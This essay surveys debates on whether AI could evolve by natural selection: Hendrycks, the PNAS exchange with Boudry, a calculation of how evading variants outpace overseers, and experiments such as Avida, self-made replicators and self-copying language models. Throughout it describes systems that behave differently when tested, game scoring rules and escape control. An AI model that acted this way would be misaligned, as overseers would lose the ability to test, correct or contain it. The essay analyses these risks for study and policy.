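Digital organisms could harm people without any intent to do so. Natural selection favours traits that help organisms leave more copies of themselves, and those traits may not suit the people who own the computers.

Suppose a programmer adds a safety check to the five-line program, a sixth line that makes it quit if the operator has posted a stop signal. The check takes one tick, so a cycle now lasts eleven ticks instead of ten. Sooner or later a mutation turns the line's first character into a comment mark, and one copy skips the check. That copy reproduces slightly faster than the others, so if it survives its first few cycles, its descendants will probably fill the memory, even if the operator never posts the signal. Posting it while both kinds are present would make matters worse, because the programs that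 still check would quit and leave all the room to the others. The check would disappear because it takes time, not because the programs want to keep running.

Harm doesn't require much intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has only five genes yet manipulates the mammals it infects. The 2021 paper *Robot Evolution* argues that evolving robots as clever as ants or wasps could also be dangerous if there were enough of them and they worked together.

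### Selfishness without motives

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applied this reasoning to AI in general. His 2024 lecture slides of the same title set out the argument in three steps. First, natural selection produces selfish behaviour. Second, natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because companies compete and the AIs that do best in that competition spread. Third, future AIs will therefore tend to be selfish, which will erode human control.

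*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls a trait "selfish" if it expands AIs' influence at people's expense, whatever the AIs' motives. An AI that helps engineers build a more intelligent successor counts as selfish if the successor is harder to understand, even if the AI did what the engineers asked.

Evolution has also produced a great deal of cooperation, so the first step needs qualifying. Bees, for example, pollinate the flowers they feed on. Hendrycks makes the narrower claim that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards other species. Bees and flowers fit this claim because each gains from the other. By the same logic, AIs could go on serving people for as long as doing so got them copied. The argument therefore depends mostly on its second step, and on who or what decides which AIs get copied.

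The philosophers Boudry and Friederich disputed that step in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They used the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. Evolution in a forest has no plan, but AI developers look ahead and choose the traits they want, which could include docility and obedience. Boudry and Friederich called this domestication and doubted that it would produce selfish machines, even in a ruthless market. But they agreed with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

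Hendrycks thought the outcome could be changed. He proposed designing AIs' motivations carefully, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the journal PNAS in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two ways AI could evolve. In a breeder scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, variants spread by their own success in an open environment, and human control gradually weakens. They argue that evolution in the ecosystem scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple replicators.

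Tierra was an ecosystem scenario because Thomas Ray did not choose which programs reproduced, though it ran inside containment. Most evolutionary methods in AI development are breeder scenarios. Müller and colleagues think some recent ones are moving towards ecosystem scenarios, and their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that improves programs for writing code. It picks a program from an archive, has a language model write a changed version, and tests the result. Successful versions can become parents, and because they are better at coding, they may also be better at improving themselves.

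They also expect digital evolution to be fast. Like Farmer and Belin, they think artificial organisms could pass on improvements they have worked out themselves. An AI system could also find working code elsewhere and add it to its own. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in an essay carried by Stuff, compares this to horizontal gene transfer, in which one organism acquires genes from another that is not its parent. Bacteria often gain antibiotic resistance this way, without evolving it themselves.

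Müller and colleagues think breeding AI might not remain safe, because developers select for intelligence, which may help a system deceive the people in charge of it. Farmers have selected cattle for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps cattle or maize escape. The researchers therefore want people to keep AI reproduction under central control, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says must be "absolute and complete". They also want regulators to treat variants of a model as genetic material and to change the selection pressures so that deception gives a system no advantage.

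### Boudry's reply and the answer to it

Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS in July 2026 with a letter titled "Domesticated, not feral". It condenses a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, in which he accepts that unsupervised evolution would be dangerous but denies that AI is close to it. Companies, regulators and customers press for AI that is helpful and obedient, and developers retrain models that misbehave. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, people chose the coding tests that largely determine which programs have offspring. Boudry therefore likens the system to a corn breeder's field rather than to bacteria evolving under an antibiotic.

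He is right about the Darwin Gödel Machine. A program that rewrites itself produces its own variation but does not control selection. The comparison would fail if programs began to alter the tests or copy themselves without passing.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2 July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered that breeding can go wrong too. As AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They added that deception gives a system leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or came from training, and that a system could use this leverage to start replicating with variation. They also cited tests in which AI systems had copied themselves, which they conceded was not a result of evolution but said could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

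Much of the reply rests on the precautionary principle. Müller and colleagues quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that when experts consider the collapse of society possible, people must plan for the worst case.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that precaution can cause deaths. Denmark and other countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over fears of blood clots, although by his account the vaccine prevented more clots than it caused. He still allows for a principle against catastrophes, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, usually a critic of precaution, also accepts.

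The Rio wording supports less than Müller and colleagues take from it. It rules out a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but it doesn't require planning only for the worst case. A ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, the most important measure here, would probably still qualify, because few people would lose much from it. Boudry endorses such a ban. The two sides disagree mainly about how close the danger is and how bad it would be.

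### How a rare variant takes over

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement about control depends on. The figures are made up. In a large population of programs, one in a million carries a change that lets it evade control. Evaders leave 5 per cent more copies than ordinary programs in each round of copying, perhaps because they ignore a limit on how much computing time they may use. After *n* rounds, the number of evaders for every ordinary program is about

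0.000001 × 1.05ⁿ.

The two kinds are equally common when this reaches 1, which happens when

n = ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln(1.05) = 13.82 ÷ 0.0488 ≈ 283.

Evaders are rare for most of that time. After 142 rounds, they make up only about one program in a thousand. An overseer who can't detect evaders until they reach 1 per cent of the population will discover them after about 189 rounds, when two-thirds of the time has passed.

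Now suppose that overseers find and delete a fraction *r* of the evaders in each round. The evaders' numbers, relative to the rest, are then multiplied by 1.05 × (1 − r) each time. They shrink if this is less than 1, which requires

r > 1 − 1 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 0.048.

Overseers must therefore remove more than about 4.8 per cent of the evaders in every round.

| Evaders removed each round | Multiplied each round by | What happens |
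|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | Equal the rest after 283 rounds |
| 2% | 1.029 | Equal the rest after 483 rounds |
| 4% | 1.008 | Equal the rest after about 1,730 rounds |
| 5% | 0.9975 | Halve about every 277 rounds |
| 10% | 0.945 | Halve about every 12 rounds |

Removing 4 per cent buys a lot of time but doesn't change the outcome, while removing 5 per cent does.

The 283 rounds would take less than five minutes if programs copied themselves every second, but almost 24 years if each round were a company's monthly release of a new model. The inherited improvements and borrowed code that worry Müller and colleagues would also increase the gain per round. If borrowed code let evaders leave twice as many copies as the rest, they would catch up in 20 rounds, and overseers would have to remove more than half of them each round.

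A new variant begins as one program, which may disappear by chance before it has copied itself. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a mutation with a small advantage survives this early stage with a probability of about twice the advantage, or one in ten here. Most evaders would therefore vanish even if overseers did nothing. But if ten arose separately, the chance that at least one survived would be roughly two in three.

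### Whether overseers can keep up

Breeders decide which programs to copy, so they can reject every bad variant they recognise. They can still fail to meet the 4.8 per cent threshold, because it is a share of all evaders, including those nobody has noticed. If an overseer finds only one evader in 25 each round and deletes every one they find, they remove 4 per cent, which is too few.

Removing organisms can also lower the removal rate. In a passage that Boudry quotes with approval, Müller and colleagues point out that imperfect containment puts the strongest selection pressure on organisms to get around it. Bacteria have responded to antibiotics in this way. According to the US National Academies, penicillin easily cured most *Staphylococcus aureus* infections when it became available in the mid-1940s, but bacteria have since evolved strong defences against all but the newest drugs.

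In the example, the number of evaders falls when overseers remove 10 per cent of them each round. If a further mutation produces evaders that the overseers catch only 4 per cent of the time, the old evaders keep declining, but the new ones increase by 0.8 per cent a round. To keep evaders from spreading, the overseers have to improve their methods as the evaders change.

Whether they could do so depends partly on how well behavioural tests work. If a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the fault. Boudry replies that dog breeders managed for millennia by judging behaviour and appearance, without knowing any genetics. But a developer who misjudges a program may copy its fault onto a million machines, while a breeder's mistake was usually confined to one dog.

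Müller and colleagues' point about intelligence implies an even lower removal rate if more intelligent systems are better at hiding. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control, which shows that skill alone does not create a tendency to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, which does not help it copy itself. A program that can write software and operate servers has skills that could help it do so. It would still need a tendency to use them for copying itself, and selection could produce that tendency only if variants with it left more copies.

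Control may also weaken because many people now share it. Once a developer publishes an AI model's parameters, anyone can copy and modify the model. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming, since users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and that breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce one dangerous type. Criminals might breed AI to attack people, but the harm would then come from human intentions.

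That reply explains where such a program would come from, but it is little reassurance about what would happen next. A criminal who selects programs for evading defences is breeding the trait that would help those programs most in the wild. A program that escaped would keep that trait, whatever its breeder had intended. This could happen even if most users selected for docility.

Domestication has not always involved a breeder. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) rejects the usual assumption that domestic species are those under human control. In one common account of how dogs originated, wolves that were less afraid of people began to feed on scraps around their camps, long before anyone chose which animals bred. AI that spreads because people find it convenient could likewise adapt to people without anyone directing the process.

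Boudry and his opponents also disagree about deception. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because they learned from text written by people, who do deceive. In his view, whether a model fools anyone has no effect on its future copies, so it has no interest of its own in deceiving. He contrasts this with a moth whose wing markings fool predators. The moth doesn't know what it is doing, but the markings spread because they helped moths survive.

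The moth also shows how his argument could stop applying. If developers keep the models that pass their tests and build new ones from them, whether a model has descendants depends on how it behaves in those tests. A model that behaves well only when tested would have an advantage over one that misbehaves openly, whether or not either intends anything. Boudry points out that companies retrain models when they catch them deceiving. Retraining removes the deception they detect and might make deception rarer overall, but it could also favour deception they can't detect. Which effect is larger depends on how good the tests are.

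Even when overseers remove evaders faster than they multiply, evaders can persist because new ones keep arising. If one program in a million turns into an evader each round, and overseers remove 10 per cent of all evaders, the number of evaders settles at about 18 per million; if they remove 5 per cent, it settles at about 400 per million. Each evader is another chance for a better one to appear. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves that the number can grow without limit even when every unauthorised lineage is dying out, if an expanding authorised population keeps producing new ones.

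Genetic engineers face a similar problem of scale. According to *Next generation biocontainment systems for engineered organisms*, American guidelines treat an engineered microbe as acceptably safe if fewer than one cell in 100 million escapes its built-in controls. That standard is strict for a flask, but it would allow nearly 10,000 cells to escape from a tank of a trillion.

### After an escape

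Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them, and that they would be very hard to eliminate. But he doesn't think this would be catastrophic. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been competing for decades, and neither has won for good. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and people would have obedient AIs to help hunt the feral ones.

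A reader of his essay added that escaped AI would be feral rather than wild. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are friendlier than wolves, because people bred their ancestors. The calculation above suggests how long inherited docility might last in escaped AI. If docility made a program leave fewer copies in the wild, less docile variants would eventually replace it. Otherwise, docility could persist for a long time.

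The comparison with parasites is reassuring only while digital organisms need people. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, which tends to limit the damage. Digital organisms depend on people in a similar way today, because people make and power their hardware. If they could ever maintain themselves, they would become competitors, and competitors sometimes drive each other extinct. Müller and colleagues fear this kind of competition, because a successful replicator would eventually take resources that people need to live. Boudry acknowledges that early humans helped exterminate several large animal species, but he considers this an exception because the animals were much less intelligent than the people hunting them, whereas feral AIs would face capable AIs on our side.

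In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated. Eradication was easier because smallpox infected only humans and caused visible symptoms. A program that ran unnoticed on many kinds of machine would be harder to eliminate. So even if Boudry is right that feral AI would be a lasting nuisance rather than a catastrophe, preventing its release would be much easier than living with it.

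### Whether this would be a major transition

Müller and colleagues think evolvable AI could bring about a major transition in evolution, a concept Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in a 1995 book. Such a transition changes how evolution works. In many cases, things that used to reproduce separately come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, as when single cells gave rise to animals. In others, a new way of passing on information appears, as when humans acquired language. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), another version of Brooks's essay, counts seven or eight such transitions in almost four billion years.

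AI that evolved by itself could qualify as a major transition in the second way, because it would pass on information in a new medium and at a new speed. Szathmáry goes further and warns that AI might replace or at least dominate humans. But major transitions fit Ray's point that earlier steps in evolution did not replace one form of life with another. Bacteria are still abundant two billion years after some of them became parts of more complex cells. So the prediction has to rest on competition for resources, which can happen with or without a major transition.

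*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* recounts a meeting at which three eminent scientists, including the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. An older objection to this idea is that it can't happen unless computers learn to replicate without any human help and keep getting better at it. That is true of replacement by evolution, but people can lose control of something long before it stops needing their help.

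### Humans and AI as one individual

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers another possibility, that AI combines with people instead of serving or replacing them. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), he and Michael Hochberg argue that humans and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection acts on them as a unit.

Biologists recognise two ways for separate reproducers to become one individual. Relatives can stay together, as the cells of an animal's body do, or unrelated partners can merge, as two microbes did to form the ancestor of plant and animal cells. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey adds a third way, in which a lineage produces something new from within itself and then starts to inherit it. He calls this "autogenic", meaning self-generated.

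Something that arises within a lineage can also break away and evolve independently. A few cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish began as an animal's own cells but now spread from one animal to another as parasites, and some have far outlived the animals they came from. Rainey argues that something humans make might become either their rival or a part of them.

He describes three routes by which AI might join with humans:

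- AI systems that don't reproduce could become so important that they affect which people have children, and how many. Selection would change, but the human–AI pair would not be an individual, because it would not reproduce as a unit.
- AI systems could evolve as separate lineages and form partnerships with humans, as the two microbes did.
- Parents could pass their AI systems on to their children, so that each child inherits both its parents' genes and a version of their AI.

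The third route needs no change to human biology. Rainey had already argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that it would be enough for people and their devices to keep adapting to each other and for the contents of parents' devices to be copied to their children's. He called such a transition "imminently realizable".

Setting up the inheritance might be easy, but the evolution would be slow. If one family's kind of AI gave the family 5 per cent more descendants per generation, and generations lasted 25 years, that kind of AI would take about 7,000 years to spread from one family in a million to half of all families. Laws, fashions and the technology would change many times before then. Inherited AI would also have to affect how many children people had, and nobody has shown that it would.

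Rainey's example of a business is more plausible on a shorter timescale. Companies compete, but they don't usually have offspring that resemble them. If an AI system held a company's routines, training methods and knowledge, its owners could copy it to a new place, where it would recruit people and build a similar company. Systems that produced more such companies would spread. Rainey expects that these systems would tend to hire and keep people who obeyed them.

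Combining with AI might not leave people in charge. When the two microbes merged, one gave rise to the nucleus, which directs the cell, and the other became the mitochondria, which supply energy and have lost most of their genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. This is possible rather than likely, because the theory doesn't predict which partner gains control. People can also do things mitochondria can't, such as leave a company or vote to regulate it. They would keep those powers only if they used them before living without AI became too difficult.

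### What only measurement can settle

Evolutionary theory says what follows if programs meet the conditions for natural selection. It doesn't say whether a particular AI system meets them. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), another letter about the PNAS article, Rana and Singh propose that regulators check for five things:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances;
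- whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting or retraining itself;
- whether anything selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding detection;
- whether it can reach the outside world, through a web browser, rented computers or robots.

Rana and Singh also want developers to record which version descends from which, and to prevent systems from acquiring computers or deploying themselves without supervision. Their checklist would be more useful than arguing about whether AI in general is domesticated, because it would show whether a given system could evolve, though not in which direction or how fast.

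That would require the numbers that the calculation above assumed. One is how often mutations produce working evaders. A language model that edits code on purpose may break it much less often than random mutation does. Another is how much evasion slows reproduction. Bacteria that resist an antibiotic often grow more slowly than others when the drug is absent, and a program that spent a tenth of its time hiding might leave fewer copies than one that didn't hide. The 5 per cent advantage could then be a disadvantage, and the evaders would die out without anyone removing them.

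Selection pressures are the hardest to know in advance because they depend on where the programs run and what other programs and people are doing. A trait that fails on a company's servers might succeed on neglected home computers, and evasive programs could lose the advantage of being rare once they are common enough for people to look for them. Researchers can measure some of this by letting variants compete in a sealed system and counting the copies of each.

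## Controlled experiments with digital organisms

### Tierra and its imaginary computer

Researchers have run such contests since January 1990, when Thomas Ray first started Tierra. Ray had planned a riskier experiment, according to Steven Levy's *Artificial Life: The Quest for a New Creation* (1992), in which his organisms would live directly in the memory of a real computer. He would have kept the computer isolated, with metal bars over its disk drive and serial port, but a careless or malicious person could still have carried an organism to another machine. The organisms would have kept evolving there, and those hardest to remove would have survived.

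Christopher Langton and Doyne Farmer suggested that Ray simulate a computer inside the real one and write the organisms in a language that only the simulated computer could run. This design also let his programs tolerate mutation, so the safety measure did not compromise the experiment. That supports the view that careful researchers can let digital organisms evolve without releasing them, though other experimenters may have to give up some of their research aims to do so.

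Tierra's programs competed for room in memory and for turns on the processor. Ray started with one program of 80 instructions, which took a little over 800 steps to copy itself. Once its descendants filled 80 per cent of the memory, a routine that Ray called the reaper began deleting programs. It mostly deleted the oldest, but it removed faulty programs sooner, and programs that ran well could last longer.

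Programs of 79 instructions soon overtook the original. Then programs of only 45 instructions appeared. Ray thought a program needed at least 60 or so to copy itself, but these used the copying code of longer programs nearby. When such parasites became too common, they drove out the hosts they depended on, and their own numbers crashed. Some hosts evolved to stop leaving behind information that the parasites needed, and later parasites evolved a way to recover it, all within about ten minutes of the start.

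In longer runs, some hosts evolved the ability to seize the processor time of any parasite that used them, and the parasites died out. The survivors then came to rely on one another's code for copying, and cheats evolved that exploited this. The cheats were programs of 27 instructions that sat between two cooperating programs and intercepted the code as it passed.

Ray designed none of this. Tierra is evidence that selection can produce parasites and cheats without any motive, and equally good evidence that it can produce defences and mutual dependence. It also supports the argument that digital organisms are worth having for the knowledge they provide. Ray could add parasites to a population or remove them, which ecologists can rarely do in a forest, and he found that their presence doubled the diversity of the other programs. He also switched off random mutation, and new kinds still appeared,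 because parasites sometimes damaged their hosts' code while using it. But Ray admitted that an ecologist watching Tierra would mostly notice what ecologists already knew, so he might have missed anything the programs did that had no parallel in nature.

### Avida and complex abilities

Most of what evolved in Tierra involved how organisms copied themselves. Avida, a later system, gives organisms extra processor time for carrying out logical operations on numbers, so selection can also favor abilities other than copying. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study how evolution can produce an ability that needs many parts working together. The hardest operation they rewarded was determining whether two 32-digit binary numbers were equal.

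About half of the populations evolved the comparison, in programs that used 17 to 43 instructions. Lenski and colleagues found that complex abilities grew out of simpler ones, provided that selection favoured the simpler ones too, though no particular intermediate step was essential. In two lineages, a mutation that halved the organism's fitness made possible a later mutation that completed the ability.

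This result is some of the best support for the knowledge argument, because it answers an old doubt about whether small steps can add up to a complex whole. It gives less support to the idea that complexity will appear if people just leave programs to run freely, as Ray hoped would happen in his reserve, because the researchers chose which simpler abilities to reward.

The study is also relevant to safety. The first organisms with a complex ability differed by only one or two mutations from parents that lacked it. If a dangerous ability evolved in the same way, an overseer who tested only for that ability might not notice it until it was complete. Someone who knew which simpler abilities it was built from would be more likely to anticipate it.

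### Organisms that beat the test

Avida also allows experiments that no one could do on living things. In the PLoS Biology article *Digital Evolution*, Lenski describes testing every mutation before it enters the population and then allowing or forbidding it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts how Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms in the Avida software from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, Avida paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a time and then began to rise. The test always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. These organisms passed the test and went back to copying quickly afterwards.

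Ofria then used the same random inputs in the test as in the ordinary environment. Organisms evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up their copying. One that did them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could later copy faster by doing them. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds in the ordinary environment and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

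This case weakens Boudry's argument that what looks like deception in AI comes from human writing. Ofria's organisms had learned nothing from people, yet selection by a test was enough to produce behaviour that defeated the test. Ofria eventually overcame this by watching what the organisms did in ordinary use. That is encouraging for Boudry's side, as long as overseers can watch AI in ordinary use as closely as Ofria could watch his organisms.

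Lehman and colleagues collected many cases in which a breeder's measure of success differed from what the breeder wanted. One system breeds repairs for faulty software and scores them by the tests they pass. When given a faulty number-sorting program, it bred a version that always returned an empty list, because the test counted an empty list as sorted. In another experiment, a candidate program deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which the scoring routine gave every candidate a perfect score. Karl Sims rewarded virtual creatures for moving quickly, hoping they would evolve legs or a snake's wriggle, but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over.

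These cases weaken the premise that people stay in control as long as they choose which programs reproduce. Breeders get what they measure, which may not be what they want. Usually the researchers noticed, changed the rule and got something closer to their aim, but they could do this because their early failures did little harm.

The collection can't show how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose 32 from 90 submissions, so it leaves out experiments that went as expected. They suggest a survey to find out. Still, the stories come from more than 50 researchers working on many kinds of system, which suggests that surprises are an ordinary part of the work.

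Selection tends to remove a safeguard that slows copying, like the stop signal check in the six-line program, but one experiment offers hope of preserving such safeguards. In a system called Aevol, researchers evolved organisms that released a substance helpful to their neighbours, then raised the cost of making it. Most populations soon lost the genes for it, but some kept them every time the researchers repeated the change. In those populations, the costly genes overlapped with genes for metabolism, so a mutation that removed one would usually damage the other. A safeguard might therefore last longer if an organism could not lose it without losing something it needed. The overlap in Aevol evolved without being designed, and nobody has shown that engineers could build one into a program of practical importance.

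### Replicators that nobody wrote

A person wrote the first organism in both Tierra and Avida, so critics such as Talbott and Cleland can say that the researchers put in the important part themselves. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started without a pre-written organism. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs of 64 random characters each. In every round, the system joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program and cut the result in half. A program could rewrite itself or its partner. Nothing rewarded copying or any other behaviour.

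Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. The researchers attributed this mainly to programs rewriting themselves and one another. Lucky starting programs could not explain it, since self-copying programs took over in only 3 of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 rounds. Random mutation was not necessary either, because takeovers were about as common without it.

Two members of that team have since helped qualify the explanation. The first study could detect replicators only after they had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that can detect a single replicator, and counted how many programs they had to check on average before finding the first.

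| How the programs arose | Programs checked before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs rewriting one another | 5 million |
| Pure chance, every character equally likely | 29 million |
| Chance, with characters in the proportions that the interacting programs tended to write | 1.7 million |
| Chance, with proportions that the researchers chose | 450,000 |
| The same, with one further adjustment | 94,000 |

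Random guessing with a suitable mix of characters therefore finds replicators faster than interaction does. Interaction matters afterwards, because a replicator can't spread without other programs to overwrite. The researchers used their knowledge of the language to choose the best mixes, so the result doesn't show that guessing without that knowledge would be as fast.

Whether replicators arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found replicators in a simulation of the Z80, a real microprocessor, where better copiers displaced earlier ones several times. In a language with only one instruction, no replicators appeared after billions of executions, though they spread readily if the researchers put one in. The shortest replicator the researchers could write in that language was 60 bytes, which may be too long to arise by chance.

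In *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, Yin (2026) tested all 262,144 rules of a certain kind for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. Patterns multiplied with 7.69 per cent of the rules. Yin estimates that 1.56 per cent pass a stricter test, in which a pattern must copy itself when alone on an empty grid and deleting single cells must usually stop the copying. Copying of this sort is uncommon but not extremely rare, though a pattern that copies itself is not necessarily able to evolve.

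These results weaken the claim that every digital organism is a human design. They only partly answer Talbott, since people still chose the languages, which included instructions that made copying easy. They also give little reason to expect digital life to assemble itself on an office computer. The experiments let any program overwrite its partner, which an ordinary operating system is built to prevent.

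### Solving problems and sparing rivals

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) asked whether replicators that nobody wrote could also become useful. They divided 524,288 random 32-byte Z80 programs into 32 groups and gave each group a formula to calculate. A program that got the answers right was certain to meet a partner in that round, while the others had a 30 per cent chance, but meeting a partner only helped programs that could copy themselves.

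Programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve formulas. The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of formulas solved fell. More compact replicators, which had room for calculation, then replaced them. The compact replicators also withstood mutation better, so they took over even when the researchers removed the reward for calculating, though they did so sooner with the reward.

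Groups that had no contact with each other solved only the simplest kind of formula. When about one meeting in twenty could be with a program from anywhere, solutions to easy formulas spread and became starting points for harder ones. Devoting the whole population to one formula at a time worked far worse, even though it gave that formula 32 times as many programs. This gives some support to Ray's belief that variety helps evolution.

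The experiments give less support to the engineering case for digital organisms. When the researchers had the system copy the programs, instead of making the programs copy themselves, the programs solved more of the harder formulas, because self-copying had used up space that calculation needed. Someone who only wants the answers would do better to evolve programs that don't copy themselves.

A problem similar to Ofria's also appeared. The researchers penalised programs for taking a long time over the calculation. In a minority of runs, programs evolved that halted early when the system was testing them but kept running when they had a partner to overwrite. These programs gave correct answers, so they were not cheating, but a difference between the test and the rest of life was again enough for selection to produce programs that behaved differently when tested.

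In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) looked for selfishness among programs that use energy for every instruction and run faster when they have more of it. Programs can steal energy from their partners, but a fifth of what they take is lost. In any single meeting, a program that steals does better than one that doesn't, but two programs that steal from each other both end up with less energy.

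Stealing nevertheless stayed rare, even when programs met at random and could not remember earlier meetings. A thief drains the energy that both programs in the pair run on, so it may run out before it finishes copying itself. Honest programs build up energy from one round to the next and can overwrite a thief before it is done. Thieves did not always disappear, and on average they made up between about 8 and 31 per cent of the population, depending on how much a theft took.

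The result also depended on how energy was distributed and on the order of events. When some places received much more energy than others, randomly paired populations collapsed into simple, poor programs, and only populations whose programs interacted with their neighbours did well. In a simplified model, the researchers reversed the outcome by changing the order of events. Thieves took over if the energy a program had just gained helped decide which program copied itself.

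Hendrycks's first step, that natural selection produces selfish behaviour, therefore looks too strong as a general law. But a program counts as "cooperative" in this experiment if it doesn't steal energy. It still reproduces by overwriting other programs, and nothing in the experiment rewards it for sparing people.

### Language models that reproduce

Hintze moved from small pieces of machine code to language models in November 2026. Most of the models were tiny, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, and contained little information beyond their own description. They reproduced by von Neumann's method, and any error a model made in writing out its description was a mutation.

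Hintze first checked whether children inherited copying errors. In the first lineage, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and the errors in the others were all fatal. Hintze therefore added a passage that the computer copied but never ran. One model turned the word "ever" into "evs.", and all 20 of its children inherited the mistake.

To see whether selection could improve the models, Hintze started with a deliberately bad copier. Only 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies, so about 24 offspring would include one or two. A hundred models at a time shared a fixed amount of computing, so copiers that were more accurate and used less computing left more descendants. The population almost failed, and for three generations no more than 12 of the 100 models could reproduce. By the sixteenth generation, 92 per cent of offspring were exact copies, and every model that could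 reproduce carried the same two mutations. Both were accidental deletions that disabled genes impairing the model.

An earlier population from the same ancestor died out in generation 18. Hintze had chosen parents by how few resources they took to make, without checking whether their offspring could reproduce. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 places as a parent, and its offspring were sterile. The selection rule was at fault, because a sterile organism would have had no advantage if the organisms had been left to reproduce on their own. This is another example of breeders rewarding the wrong thing, and it weakens the hope that evolution will improve whatever people hand over to it.

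Hintze also followed single lineages to see what they kept. One carried an abridged short story, which gave its models no advantage. After 300 steps, the story had lost its title and shrunk from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, while the resources needed to make a copy had fallen more than 20,000-fold. Another carried 100 facts. After 300 steps, 26 of them contained errors, and the model could answer only 84 of the 100 questions.

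A third lineage had to evolve a controller for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. It began with a score of 47.5 per cent, no better than chance, and played perfectly after 107 steps, or 75 minutes on one graphics processor. Traits improved when selection rewarded them and decayed when they didn't affect selection. This weakens the hope that digital successors would carry human culture forward just because they began with it. The culture would have to keep helping them leave more descendants, or something else would have to protect it.

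#### Copying the parameters

Training a new model for every child takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also had models pass their parameters directly to their children, with random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations of these models on the same game at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Scores rose from 50 per cent to an average of only 57 to 60 per cent. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as harmful mutations accumulated.

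Twelve other populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, an error had turned the instruction that altered the parameters into a comment, as in the five-line program. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which exact copies of a parent could not reproduce, and all 80 died out.

Lehman and colleagues describe an earlier example, in which digital organisms that could evolve their own mutation rate reduced it to zero. Mutations are usually harmful, so a lineage benefits immediately from avoiding them and is harmed only later, when it can't adapt. This makes runaway evolution less likely in systems that can copy themselves perfectly. That is only partly reassuring, because a program that has stopped evolving may still keep copying itself.

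#### A real model and its child

For the last experiment, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest general-purpose language models, with about 600 million parameters. It was too small to write a description that could be used to reproduce it, so Hintze trained it to do so. An untrained child model of the same design then learned from up to two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of the parent's output.

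The child learned to pass on the description almost exactly but learned much less of what its parent knew. On standard tests, its lead over random guessing was about a third of its parent's. It kept more of the facts its parent was surest of than of the rest, so a chain of such children would probably grow more ignorant and more conventional. Hintze's projections suggest that further teaching might never close the gap, though the data are inconclusive.

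Making this child model took about two days on a rented processor and cost 100 to 200 dollars. Making a population of 100 better-trained ones would take about four and a half years on a consumer graphics card. Hintze concludes that evolving capable models in this way is not feasible for now, though cheaper computing could change that.

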